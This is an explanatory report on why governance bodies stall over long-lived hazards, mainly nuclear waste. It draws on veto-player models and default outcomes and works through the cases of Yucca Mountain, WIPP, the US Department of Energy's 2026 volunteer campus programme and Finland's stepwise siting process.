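# Can governance bodies with multi-decade mandates avoid deadlock over long-term hazardous technology?

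## What does deadlock mean for a hazard that lasts for decades?

A long-lived hazard is a danger that people must manage for decades or longer. Governments have the longest experience of this with nuclear waste. Contaminated land and the loss of species raise similar problems, and advanced artificial intelligence may need oversight for as long while changing far faster. In each case politicians give a public body a mandate (its task, powers and term, set down in a law or treaty) and leave office long before the work ends. Many such bodies stall, sometimes because the people involved cannot agree on what to do and sometimes after they have agreed. The question is how much this depends on the body's design, meaning how it votes, who can remove its members, and when it must review its decisions.

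### Spent fuel and where it goes

Spent fuel, or used reactor fuel, stays highly radioactive for tens of thousands of years. Its radioactivity takes about 100,000 years to fall to roughly that of the uranium ore it came from, according to figures for both periods from Posiva, the company that manages Finland's spent fuel, in tv3.lt's *Pavojingą kurą laidos po žeme*. The world's reactors had discharged 447,758 tonnes of spent fuel by 24 June 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency count reported in ANS's *IAEA releases interactive tool on global spent nuclear fuel*. About 126,000 tonnes of that went to reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium but leaves waste of its own. The other 322,000 tonnes or so are in storage.

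Storage is either wet, in pools of water, or dry, in concrete or metal casks. Neither is an emergency, but both work only as long as somebody guards the site, inspects the containers, replaces what wears out and pays for all of it.

A deep repository, a mined facility for permanent disposal hundreds of metres underground, is meant to end that dependence. Posiva's design seals the fuel in canisters of iron and copper and places them in bedrock 400 to 450 metres down, surrounded by bentonite clay. The clay cushions the canister against shifts in the rock and limits the movement of groundwater towards it. An official of STUK, Finland's nuclear safety regulator, explained in Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) that safety depends on canister, clay and rock together, so that no single failure releases the contents. Once workers have filled and closed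 the tunnels, nobody should need to maintain them.

Arranging this takes longer than a career. The Finnish utility Teollisuuden Voima began looking for sites in the 1980s, according to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*. In 1994 Parliament banned the export and import of spent fuel. Posiva selected a site at Olkiluoto, on the west coast, in 1999. Parliament ratified the government's decision in principle in 2001, and tunnelling began in 2004 for Onkalo, an underground research facility. Posiva received the construction licence in 2015. In October 2026 the government granted the operating licence, the first in the world for a repository of this kind, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026). Posiva must still complete its commissioning tests and has not named an opening date. It expects the repository to operate into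 the 2120s, about 140 years after the search for sites began, according to Svenska Yle's *Posiva ansöker om tillstånd att ta i bruk slutförvaringen av använt kärnbränsle*.

Some of that time goes to geology and engineering, because crews have to study the rock from inside and the fuel arrives over decades as the reactors produce it. Some goes to consent and licensing. The result is a single facility for 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, equal to about 2% of the amount now in storage worldwide.

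Spent fuel is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) reports that the department controlled 144 waste sites at the end of the 1990s, and that more than 100 of them would need "long-term stewardship". This means protecting people and land from whatever remains after the clean-up stops.

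### Deadlock and justified delay

Deadlock is a lasting failure to make a needed decision, to carry out one already made, or to revise it properly.

A government may never decide what to do about a long-lasting hazard. Barke and Gurley (2014), in *Public Policy Models in Deep Time*, explained why this happens so easily by separating policy time, which is how long a problem lasts, from political time, which is how long institutions pay attention to it. Budgets and elections run on cycles of less than about four years, while nuclear waste remains hazardous for thousands. Anyone in office can postpone the decision at little risk, because no single year of delay does visible harm and the people who will eventually be harmed, many of whom are not yet born, have no vote and no lobby.

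Deadlock can also mean that a government makes a decision but doesn't carry it out. The best-known example is Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site that Congress picked for American spent fuel, which has never received any.

Deadlock can also mean that the same decision keeps being reopened. A new minister orders a review, the review reopens the choice of site, and an election comes before anyone settles it again. This form is easy to miss because everyone involved is busy and each review may be sensible on its own.

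Not every long wait is a deadlock. Finland's 2001 decision required Posiva to confirm the surface surveys by investigating the rock at the depth where the canisters would go, and Posiva did not reach that depth until 2010. The nine-year delay looks justified because the regulator and Posiva could say what they still needed to find out, they were digging to find it out, and a bad result would have changed the plan.

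It is harder to tell deadlock from justified delay while the delay is happening, because an opponent of any project can always name one more study. Uncertainty doesn't settle the question either. The National Research Council observed that people in charge of contaminated sites often have to make repeated decisions without adequate scientific and technical knowledge. If incomplete knowledge were enough to justify waiting, they would wait forever. A more useful sign is whether both sides agreed on a stopping point for the delay before they knew the answer.

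For comparing institutions, success then means that the body reaches a decision in reasonable time, somebody carries it out, the decision survives a change of government, and people can correct it if it turns out to be wrong. "Reasonable" is the least precise of these terms because it depends on what people would learn by waiting another year and what problems the delay would cause. Ten more years matter little for fuel in sound casks with room to spare, but matter more where the stores are nearly full.

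Speed alone would be a poor measure. A government that picks a site in six months and loses it at the next election has achieved less than one that takes fifteen years and builds. One that picks and builds quickly but then finds water in the tunnels may have done worse than either. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, a study of how readily political systems change policy, Tsebelis (1995) declined to call either quickness or stability good in itself, because people who dislike the existing policy want a system that can change it quickly and people who like it want the opposite. He did allow that decisiveness matters when a shock upsets an arrangement that was working or, as is often the case with long-lived hazards, when failing to decide would leave things worse than they are now.

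### Veto players and default outcomes

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the existing policy. It can be a president, a chamber of parliament, a party in a coalition or, for a waste site, a town with the right to refuse it. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their preferences move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally (a split party may supply the few votes that a proposal lacks). He measured this by the set of alternatives that could defeat the existing policy. No change is possible if the set is empty, while a large set makes change possible but doesn't guarantee it.

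The effect of deadlock also depends heavily on the default outcome, which is what happens if the players reach no decision. The default is often the policy already in force, but it can be something else.

In an invented example, policies for spent fuel lie on a line from 0 to 100, where 0 means burying everything as fast as possible and 100 means leaving everything in surface stores indefinitely. Existing policy is at 50. Three veto players prefer 20, 45 and 70, and each accepts a proposal only if it is closer to their preference than existing policy is.

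With the default at 50, the player at 20 is 30 points away and accepts anything below 50. The player at 45 is 5 points away and accepts only points between 40 and 50. The player at 70 is 20 points away and accepts only points between 50 and 90. No point satisfies all three, so no proposal passes.

Take away the third player's veto and the points between 40 and 50 can pass. (Taking away the middle player's veto instead would achieve nothing, because the players at 20 and 70 still pull in opposite directions. Distance matters here more than the head count.)

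If all three players get their vetoes back but the default changes to 100, failure to agree means the programme lapses and the fuel stays on the surface indefinitely. The players at 20 and 45 now prefer any other point on the line to the default. The player at 70 is 30 points from the default and accepts anything between 40 and 100. Points between 40 and 100 can therefore pass, which ends the deadlock without changing anyone's preferences or removing a veto.

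Where in that range the policy lands depends on who gets to make the proposal. The table assumes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Default | Who holds a veto | What can pass | Result if the player at 20 proposes | Result if the player at 70 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All three | Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | Players at 20 and 45 | Between 40 and 50 | Just over 40 | 50 |
| 100 | All three | Between 40 and 100 | Just over 40 | 70 |
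| 80 | All three | Between 60 and 80 | Just over 60 | 70 |
| 0 | All three | Between 0 and 40 | 20 | Just under 40 |

As the rows for 100 and 0 show, both defaults break the deadlock, but every policy that can pass lies above 40 when the default is 100 and below 40 when it is 0. The player who minds the default least has the most bargaining power, because that player loses least if no agreement is reached. That is the player at 70 when the default is 100 and the player at 20 when it is 0. Whoever writes the default has therefore already made a good part of the decision. Any move away from 50 still hurts one of the three players, which is why the policy was stuck there. A harsher default only makes that player accept the loss.

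This power of the default is a standard result in political economy. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official who wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to voters. If they reject it, a fall-back set by law takes effect. When the fall-back is below what the median voter wants, cutting it further never lowers the budget that voters approve, and may raise it, because voters may accept a larger budget to avoid a worse fall-back.

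Oregon later came close to testing this. Before 1987, school districts whose voters rejected a budget often fell back to a very low level of spending, or to nothing. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by using the fall-back as a threat. School budgets are very different from nuclear waste, but the mechanism is the same. A default that people fear pushes them to agree, but it also gives power to whoever drafts the proposal. Making the default more comfortable protects everyone else from that power, but also lets them stall.

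In a newer model, from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the proposer can keep making proposals, each adjusted to whatever the legislature last accepted. Under fairly broad conditions, she then gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. If that held everywhere, defaults would matter much less than control of the agenda. But each of the three players in the example can refuse every offer and so hold the policy at 50. The default still matters where individual players have real vetoes, and programmes for long-lived hazards tend to have several such players.

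A default policy can also become less suitable as conditions change. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, studied joint programmes of the German federal and state governments and of the European Community, which in practice needed unanimous or nearly unanimous consent. Unanimity seems harmless when partners first negotiate, because anyone who dislikes the deal can stay out and carry on alone. Once they are in a standing arrangement with no exit, failure to agree keeps the old common policy in force, and a single member who still prefers it can block any change even as it becomes less suited to conditions. His main European case was farm subsidies. Spending on price guarantees rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, under a policy that almost everyone by then considered a failure. Members of such a system may also have given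 up the power to act alone, which leaves them unable to fix the problem separately.

Deadlock over spent fuel has the same structure, but the fuel also accumulates. Until a repository opens, it stays in interim stores, which fill up. *The World Nuclear Waste Report* (2019), a critical survey, argued that the lack of repositories was shifting risk onto interim stores that were running out of capacity, and put Finland's storage for spent fuel at 93% full. A country can build more storage, so full stores add pressure to decide but don't set a fixed deadline. Even so, doing nothing had different consequences in 2019 than in 1990, because the stores had been filling in the meantime.

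The example suggests that deadlocks of this kind do end on their own, once the default becomes bad enough to force a deal, but that the wait can leave some players worse off than when they started. If the default drifts upwards from 50 as the stores fill, nothing can pass until it goes beyond 70, the point that the most reluctant player wanted. Once it reaches 80, points between 60 and 80 can pass. The player at 20, who wanted quick burial, can then hope for just over 60 at best, which is worse for that player than the original 50.

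Whatever policy the three then agree on, say 65, becomes the new default. It is as stuck as the old one, because these players can't agree to change any policy from 20 to 70. So the vetoes that block a decision will also protect it after it is made, which helps it survive a change of government but makes mistakes harder to correct.

### Institutional constancy

Vetoes can keep a policy in place, but they cannot ensure that people carry it out well for sixty years. LaPorte and Keller (1996) took up this concern in *Assuring institutional constancy*. They argued that the public increasingly expects organisations that run hazardous systems to show institutional constancy, which means keeping their commitments across generations of staff and leaders.

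Their argument begins with how public agencies ordinarily learn, which is by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting. This works only when errors show up soon, while they are small and the people responsible are still around. Suppose a type of canister starts to leak after 300 years. By then workers will have buried thousands of them, and nobody who chose the design will be there to learn from it. People living near the site cannot yet see the results that matter, so they can only judge whether the agency will go on doing what it promised.

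Accepting a repository means relying on managers and ministers who have not yet been appointed. A resident may trust today's officials and still refuse because they expect a later government to cut the monitoring budget. This suspicion is reasonable. Barke and Gurley pointed to the same weakness in long-term policy generally: the choice that is best now may conflict with the choice that looks best later, so a promise about the distant future has little credibility unless something binds successors to it. Doubts about what a government will do in 2080 can therefore block a decision today. Yet refusing a repository usually means continued surface storage, which depends on future institutions far more than a sealed mine does.

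LaPorte and Keller sorted the remedies into conditions for will and conditions for capacity. Will requires a formal goal of holding to the original agreement, respected leaders who publicly commit to it, and staff norms that outlast any one cohort. It also requires outside pressure from regulators and citizens' groups strong enough to notice when the commitment slips. For capacity, the organisation must have the technical and administrative means to keep its promises, and must reward the people who do that work. It also needs money for passing knowledge from one generation of workers to the next, analysts who examine how present choices will affect the future, and a way to detect failures early and repair them.

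The list is sensible, but it is closer to a set of informed proposals than a finding. LaPorte and Keller themselves admitted that there was almost no systematic evidence on what produces constancy. That gap seems to have persisted. Long Now's *organizational continuity* project began a formal study of very old institutions in 2019, and its organisers still found surprisingly few data-driven studies of why such organisations last. Studying the survivors also cannot show which features helped without a comparison group of organisations that had the same features and died.

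An institution that never departs from its commitments will also keep its bad ones. The decision in principle, the canister design and the monitoring plan all rest on what people knew at the time, and over a century some of that will turn out to be wrong. But every provision for changing course gives a later government a way to abandon the commitment, which is what the distrustful resident expected.

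Steinberg (2009), in *Institutional Resilience Amid Political Change*, writing about the conservation of species, offered the most useful way of easing this. He counted an institution as resilient if it goes on fulfilling its core mission while conditions change around it, even if its rules, parts and strategies all change along the way. Conversely, an institution can perish while its staff, budget and procedures carry on as before, if the mission has gone. He criticised earlier research on long-lasting local institutions for examining what made them endure without asking what kept them committed to protecting anything. His own answer was political: a mission lasts when it has a constituency, a varied set of people who will organise to defend it when somebody threatens it. (He acknowledged that his detailed proposals were speculative.)

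On this reading, the purpose stays constant while the means can change. This distinction is harder to apply in a dispute than to state. If a government drops its repository and pays for another eighty years of surface storage, its supporters will say it has changed only the means and its opponents will say it has given up the purpose, and both can be honest. Somebody must have the authority to decide, which brings back the problem of veto players.

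The National Environmental Policy Institute's *Rolling Stewardship* (1999) set out a more modest approach. The present generation cannot determine what later ones will do, so it should make sure that the next one knows where the contamination is, has the tools to deal with it, and can pass on both the knowledge and the tools. This avoids locking anyone into an old mistake, but it gives very little assurance to residents who are being asked to accept a repository now.

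Finland's arrangement falls between the two. Posiva applied for an operating licence until the end of 2070, Svenska Yle reported, but expects to need the repository for another fifty years after that. The commitment is firm enough for Posiva to start burying fuel, but a future government, most of whose members are not yet born, will have to decide whether the burial continues.

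## Why did the United States stall over nuclear waste?

The United States government is decades late in taking spent fuel from nuclear power stations. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Department of Energy signed contracts with the nuclear utilities that obliged it to start taking their fuel by 31 January 1998, but it has still not opened a site for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 86,000 tonnes at American power stations in 2021 and expected about 2,000 more each year, which would make roughly 96,000 tonnes by now. The Spokesman-Review's *5 states strike nuclear deals with feds* gives a similar figure of more than 95,000 tonnes, including some other radioactive waste, and WPLN News' *Tennessee remains in running for U.S. nuclear waste site* (2026) counts 80 storage sites. On these figures, the country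 holds around three-tenths of all the spent fuel in storage worldwide.

### The search for a site

The 1982 Act required the department to nominate at least five sites, study three of them in depth and recommend one to the president. So that one state would not have to take all the waste, the department would also look for a second repository, and the first could hold no more than 70,000 tonnes until the second opened.

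Once the president had recommended a site, the state's governor or legislature had 60 days to file a notice of disapproval, which would block the site unless both houses of Congress voted to override it within 90 sitting days. The default favoured the state, because its objection stood if Congress did nothing. But an override needed only a simple majority, and members from the other 49 states had an obvious reason to vote for one, since they didn't want the repository in their own states. Even after an override, the department would need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent safety regulator, and money from Congress every year.

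The bargain broke down within four years. In May 1986 the department picked sites in Texas, Washington state and Nevada for detailed study and suspended its search for the second repository, which had centred on granite in the East and the upper Midwest. Officials said that slower growth in nuclear power had made a second site less urgent. The West now expected to take the East's waste, and Western politicians suspected that the administration had suspended the search to protect its candidates in that autumn's elections.

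In December 1987 Congress amended the Act, as part of a large budget bill, so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 160 kilometres north-west of Las Vegas. It also cancelled the second repository. Congress had respectable reasons, since studying three sites in depth had become very expensive and Yucca Mountain had come out well in the department's own comparison. But the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada, where people still call the law the "Screw Nevada bill", had two representatives and little seniority in the Senate.

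The amendments also required the department to stop work and ask Congress for new instructions if Yucca Mountain proved unsuitable, so the default was now no repository at all. The department also could not build a central store for spent fuel until the NRC had authorised a repository. Congress wanted to assure any host that the store would not become permanent, but this restriction meant that anyone who stopped Yucca Mountain also stopped the central store. Congress offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once fuel arrived, if the state gave up its right to object, but Nevada never accepted.

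### The missed deadline

In January 1998 the department was still studying the rock. It had argued that it had no obligation to the utilities until a repository existed, but federal judges rejected this in 1996, and the utilities sued for the cost of storing the fuel. The department's financial report for 2024 put the damages paid by that September at about $11 billion and the remaining liability at roughly $38 billion to $45 billion. The liability estimate depends on when the department starts to collect the fuel, so it tends to grow when that date is pushed back.

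The source of the money matters as much as the amount. The government pays these damages from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards against the United States, so Congress never has to vote on them. Nearly everyone can live with this arrangement. The utilities recover much of what they spend on storage, sound casks last for decades, and all federal taxpayers share a bill that few of them have heard of. Oregon's school districts lost much of their power to frighten voters once the fall-back budget became tolerable, and something similar seems to have happened here. If the damages had come out of the department's own budget, each year of delay would have been less comfortable for its officials and the committees that fund it, who were able to change the default. Nobody can say whether that would have produced a repository.

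### From override to limbo

In February 2002 President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain. Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, also a Republican, filed the state's objection in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override it in May and the Senate followed in July, so Nevada lost the only veto the Act gave it. The state could still oppose the project in court, through its control over water rights and through its two senators.

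The Act gave the department 90 days to apply for a licence, but it took six years. Part of the delay came from a 2004 court ruling that struck down a safety standard because it covered only the first 10,000 years. The National Academy of Sciences had advised the government to cover the period of greatest risk, which comes much later. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually extended the standard to a million years. The department filed its application, of about 8,600 pages, in June 2008. The NRC then had three years to decide, with a possible fourth, and construction could not start if it failed to reach a decision.

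By then Harry Reid of Nevada, a longtime opponent of the project, led the Senate majority, and Barack Obama had promised during his presidential campaign to end it. In March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application permanently. A panel of the NRC's administrative judges refused in June, ruling that the department could not cancel an application Congress had ordered. The commissioners reviewed the ruling and split two to two, with the fifth recused. A tie could not overturn the panel, so the application remained pending. But the administration had stopped asking for money and Congress had stopped providing it. In September 2011 the commissioners told the panel to suspend the case for lack of funds, halting the review the department had tried to end.

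Aiken County, South Carolina, where weapons waste is stored awaiting a repository, sued with others to restart the review. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for them two to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an agency may not disregard a law because it disagrees with the policy, and that the NRC had to continue for as long as it had money. It had about $11 million. The dissenting judge, Merrick Garland, thought the order pointless because this was far too little to complete the licensing. The NRC's staff used the money to finish their safety evaluation, but the proceeding then stopped again because the court could not order Congress to supply more.

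The Trump administration asked Congress for funds to license Yucca Mountain in three successive budgets, failed each time, and dropped the request in 2020. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*, the site remains the designated one and its application is still on file, but the licensing hearing is suspended and construction is not authorized. Opponents have blocked the project for more than fifteen years without ever having the votes to repeal the law behind it.

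### Was Yucca Mountain a sound site?

Defenders of the project say that the science was good and that politicians killed it, and they have strong evidence. The GAO concluded in 2011 that the department had ended the programme for policy reasons, not technical or safety ones. NRC staff completed their evaluation in January 2015 and found that the design met the rules for keeping people safe after closure. If bad politics led Congress to pick a worse site, one would expect the regulator's own experts to have found the fault.

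The staff advised the commissioners against authorising construction because the department lacked full control of the land and had not obtained water rights, which Nevada had refused to grant. The state's opposition had therefore helped create the only obstacle the staff named.

Even so, a staff evaluation is only one side of a licensing case. Nevada and others had raised roughly 300 technical and legal objections, and the hearing at which judges would have tested them never took place. Some of the objections were serious. The rock is fractured and lies above the water table, where oxygen can corrode metal, so the department planned to protect the waste packages from dripping water with titanium shields. Workers would install them shortly before closure, about a century after the first fuel arrived. The safety case therefore assumed that a future government would pay for thousands of titanium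 shields, the kind of promise that LaPorte and Keller worried institutions might not keep.

On balance, the project's defenders are right about why it stopped, and their case that it was safe is good but untested. Because the hearing was stopped, the country never got a public ruling on the evidence, which might have gone against either Nevada or the department.

### The repository that opened

The United States has a working deep repository, though not for spent fuel. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) lies about 655 metres down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It takes "transuranic" waste from the nuclear weapons programme, mostly tools, clothing, rags and sludge contaminated with plutonium. The salt flows slowly under pressure and will close around the drums.

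In the early 1970s, local leaders in Carlsbad, where potash mining was in decline, invited the federal government in, but the state was more wary. Congress authorised the plant in 1979 and told the department to consult New Mexico, but gave the state no veto. New Mexico sued in 1981 and settled for an agreement it could enforce in court. The state also had the Environmental Evaluation Group, a team of scientists whom the department funded but who checked its work on the state's behalf. When federal officials tried to begin shipments in 1991 without a new law, the state went to court again and stopped them.

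Congress then passed the WIPP Land Withdrawal Act of 1992, which gave New Mexico most of what it had fought for. The act banned spent fuel and high-level waste from the site, capped the volume at about 175,600 cubic metres, and required the Environmental Protection Agency to certify the plant and recertify it every five years. It also promised the state $20 million a year for more than a decade. Separately, the state regulates the plant through a hazardous-waste permit, because much of the waste also contains ordinary toxic chemicals. The first shipment arrived in March 1999.

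The limits made the plant smaller and also gave an assurance to residents who feared that a pilot plant would grow into the national dump. Those residents could point to a statute, a permit and a court agreement, and the federal government would have to overcome all three in public to break its promise. The assurance is strong but not permanent, because a later Congress can still amend the statute.

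In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, and nine days later a waste drum burst there. Workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed nitrate salts in the drum with an organic, wheat-based cat litter instead of a mineral one, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. The ventilation system let a small amount of plutonium and americium escape to the surface, and about twenty workers received low internal doses. The plant took no waste for nearly three years, so drums accumulated at weapons sites around the country. New Mexico used its permit powers to penalise the Department of Energy, which agreed to a $74 million settlement.

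The accident weakened WIPP as evidence that the department can be trusted. The department's own investigators found that better management would have prevented the release. The Environmental Evaluation Group had closed in 2004, after the department stopped paying for it, though there is no evidence that it would have caught a packing error in another part of the state. The accident also showed that the plant could survive a serious failure, and operations resumed in January 2017 under stricter rules. The error had appeared while the people responsible were still at work and the state had the power to punish it, an opportunity that would not exist if a canister leaked after 300 years.

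### What stopped Yucca Mountain

The 1987 decision to impose a single site on Nevada, which many people blame for the stall, was as much a response to deadlock as a cause of it. The search among several sites was already failing by 1986, with every candidate state opposed. The decision did make Nevada a permanent opponent and left no fallback. WIPP also complicates the explanation, since New Mexico never had a formal right to refuse it. New Mexico did have a willing town and enough legal power to obtain terms it could accept, and Nevada had neither. Congress offered Nevada money in exchange for silence, while New Mexico got money and enforceable limits.

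People also had good reason to distrust the Department of Energy, especially in Nevada, where the government had tested nuclear weapons for decades and played down the fallout. However, the same department ran WIPP in New Mexico, so distrust alone cannot be enough to stop a repository. Outside checks made up for some of the distrust there. Proposals to hand American waste to an independent organisation are also based on the view that distrust of the department contributed to the stall.

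Congress's annual control of funding explains how the project stopped. Without it, the 2010 withdrawal would have failed once the NRC's judges rejected it. Utility customers had paid tens of billions of dollars into the Nuclear Waste Fund for the repository, but the department could not spend any of it without an annual vote. Yet WIPP also depends on annual appropriations and has received them for decades, through changes of government. Annual funding gives opponents an easy way to block a project, but only if they hold the right positions in Congress.

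The dispute was between Nevada and nearly everyone else more than between the parties. A Democratic president and Senate leader ended the project, but about half of the House Democrats had voted for it in 2002, and Nevada's Republicans opposed it as firmly as its Democrats. In 2018 the House passed a bill to revive it by 340 to 72. A Republican president gave up on it in 2020, with Nevada competitive in that year's election. Nevada was easy to outvote in 1987, but two decades later it was more important because it had the Senate leader, an early place in the presidential primaries and electoral votes that either party could win.

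These explanations fit together because the two sides needed different things. Supporters had to win the site decision, the override, the licence and then an appropriation every year for decades, while Nevada needed to win only once, when sympathetic officials held office. After that, the project would stay stopped unless Congress funded it again. This account attributes the stall more to the structure of the process than to any one opponent. It implies that a project with fewer determined opponents could get through the same process, as WIPP did, and that voluntary siting would remove only some of the obstacles.

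### A voluntary search

Private companies tried to get round the impasse by building interim stores. The NRC licensed one in Andrews County, Texas, in 2021, over the state's objections. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by six to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, that neither the state nor a local landowning company could challenge the licence in court, because they had not been parties to the NRC's proceeding. The justices did not decide whether the NRC has the power to license such stores. A licensed company also still needs customers and state support. Texas had banned this kind of storage by law, and Holtec, which held a similar licence in New Mexico, gave up its site there later in 2025 after that state legislated against it.

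In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste disposal with fuel factories, enrichment, reprocessing and perhaps reactors and data centres. It received 28 applications from 26 states, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026), and in July it chose Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as contenders. It forecast that a campus would bring up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs. Representative Mike Levin, a California Democrat, said in a statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review that states were "raising their hands" to accept waste for the first time in decades.

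The five states each signed a memorandum of understanding, which Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) described as no firm commitment by either government. Straight Arrow's *The US has a nuclear waste problem* overstated this when it reported that all five had agreed to accept the country's waste. The State of Oklahoma's *Memorandum of understanding with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) commits no money, gives nobody a right to sue and authorises no facility. In it, the two sides promised to negotiate a binding host agreement later.

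Idaho's memorandum, at least, did settle one important term of that later deal. The host agreement "shall provide for the acceptance of out-of-state used nuclear fuel", according to the text quoted in Missoula Current's *Nuke deal would require Idaho to store radioactive waste*. Idaho could therefore walk away, but it had little room to take the factories and refuse the fuel. Its governor, Brad Little, nonetheless called disposal over the state's main aquifer "a nonstarter", Corbin reports in *In nuke campus talks, Idaho gov says protecting aquiver is ‘nonnegotiable’*.

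Idaho also won a federal commitment on spent fuel in a 1995 court settlement, which limited shipments into the state and required the federal government to remove the fuel already there. The memorandum requires both sides to resolve any conflict with that settlement before a host agreement takes effect. The lieutenant governor told Missoula Current that the state had already modified the settlement several times and that doing so again would not be a problem. That flexibility is useful to a state that wants a nuclear industry, but it also shows residents who relied on the 1995 terms that later officials, in Idaho as well as in Washington, can trade those terms away.

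Money is another weak point. POWER's *Five States Emerge as Finalists for DOE’s Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) reports that the campuses would run mainly on private and state capital, though the department could add grants or loan guarantees. In its request to the states, the Department of Energy (2026) described federal support as conditional, time-limited and subject to appropriations. A host would therefore take on waste that lasts for many thousands of years in return for help that Congress could stop in any budget. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic of the department, told Straight Arrow that the programme was playing down its real aim of finding a dump.

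West Virginia tested that suspicion when it joined as a sixth contender in September 2026. Young, in *W.Va. Becomes 6th State In Nuclear Initiative*, reported the prospect of tens of thousands of jobs. State officials had offered several locations, including an old quarry near Harpers Ferry with Civil War links. According to Homeland Security News Wire, residents and local officials learned about the quarry proposal only after the state had submitted it, and objected over groundwater, heritage and development. Republican state lawmakers also raised concerns.

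West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, first told his energy office to consider the sites only for power generation and manufacturing, not for storing spent fuel. The programme left little room for that, and on 30 September, the deadline for a host agreement, the office wrote that it could not sign one, as the Weirton Daily Times reported in *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (2026). The state had been in the programme for less than a month.

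The federal government imposed nothing on West Virginia, which is why the case matters for explanations of Yucca Mountain. The people near the quarry were in much the same position towards their governor as Nevada had been towards Congress in 1987, because the state's consent did not include theirs. However, West Virginia left before anyone had spent years or billions of dollars on the site, whereas Nevada's opposition prevailed after about $15 billion of work.

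On 1 December 2026 the department said it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. WPLN News took this to mean that Louisiana and Idaho were out, but Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reports that the Idaho governor's office said its talks were continuing. Local disagreement also persists. Commissioners in three Tennessee counties, Rhea, Clay and Morgan, voted against the campus that autumn, but the state stayed in the running with all three still on its list. Several Oklahoma towns have expressed interest, which may make that state's bid more like Carlsbad's.

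The host agreements could still include the protections New Mexico obtained, such as a volume cap, a state permit and a right to go to court, but little in the memorandums requires them to. A state's consent is also not enough. Congress would have to pass legislation before Oklahoma's campus could go ahead, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law designates. Until Congress acts, the utilities will keep storing the fuel and collecting damages for it.

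## How did Finland, Sweden and Canada reach a decision?

Most countries that have looked for a repository site have failed at least once. The fullest count is in the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015). The board, a federal body that reviews the Department of Energy's waste programme, reconstructed 24 searches in ten countries from official papers, internal memoranda, scholarship and interviews. It treated a search as over once the organisation in charge had chosen a site and a legislature, municipality or tribe had approved or rejected it. It described each outcome in a line or two, without scoring it.

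The 24 entries cover 21 searches, because four entries are stages of the American search that ended at Yucca Mountain. By 2015, four searches had produced a site where work was still going ahead, in Finland, Sweden, France and New Mexico (WIPP). Another three were under way, and 14 had stopped or stalled. Only one of the 14, a Swiss search in granite, ended for purely technical reasons.

National programmes did better than individual site searches, because several countries tried again after a search failed. The board judged six of the ten programmes to be on track. Since then Finland has licensed its repository, Sweden has started building and Canada has chosen a site. The Swiss waste organisation proposed a site in 2022, and its French counterpart applied for permission to build in 2023. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States still have no agreed site for their spent fuel.

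### Finland

Finland's government set a timetable in 1983, when nobody knew where the repository would go. It called for choosing a site by the end of 2000 and starting disposal around 2020.

The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 then fixed the order of decisions. The government must first make a "decision in principle" that the project is in the overall interest of society, which it cannot do unless the council of the host municipality agrees. Parliament can ratify or reject that decision but cannot amend it. A construction licence and an operating licence follow, each after its own safety review. This approach is called stepwise decision-making. It divides a long programme into stages, each with its own decision and some chance to turn back. That chance gets smaller as the programme proceeds. A municipality can use its veto only at the decision in principle, so it cannot withdraw later because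 of what excavation reveals.

More than 100 locations passed the utilities' first technical screening, according to the Review Board. The utilities narrowed these down to four municipalities: Eurajoki (which includes Olkiluoto), Loviisa, Kuhmo and Äänekoski. Surveys found majority support only in Eurajoki and Loviisa, the two that already had reactors. Eurajoki's council had opposed a repository before changing its position in the 1990s. It voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, without a referendum. The government made the decision in principle that December, days before the date set 17 years earlier, and Parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

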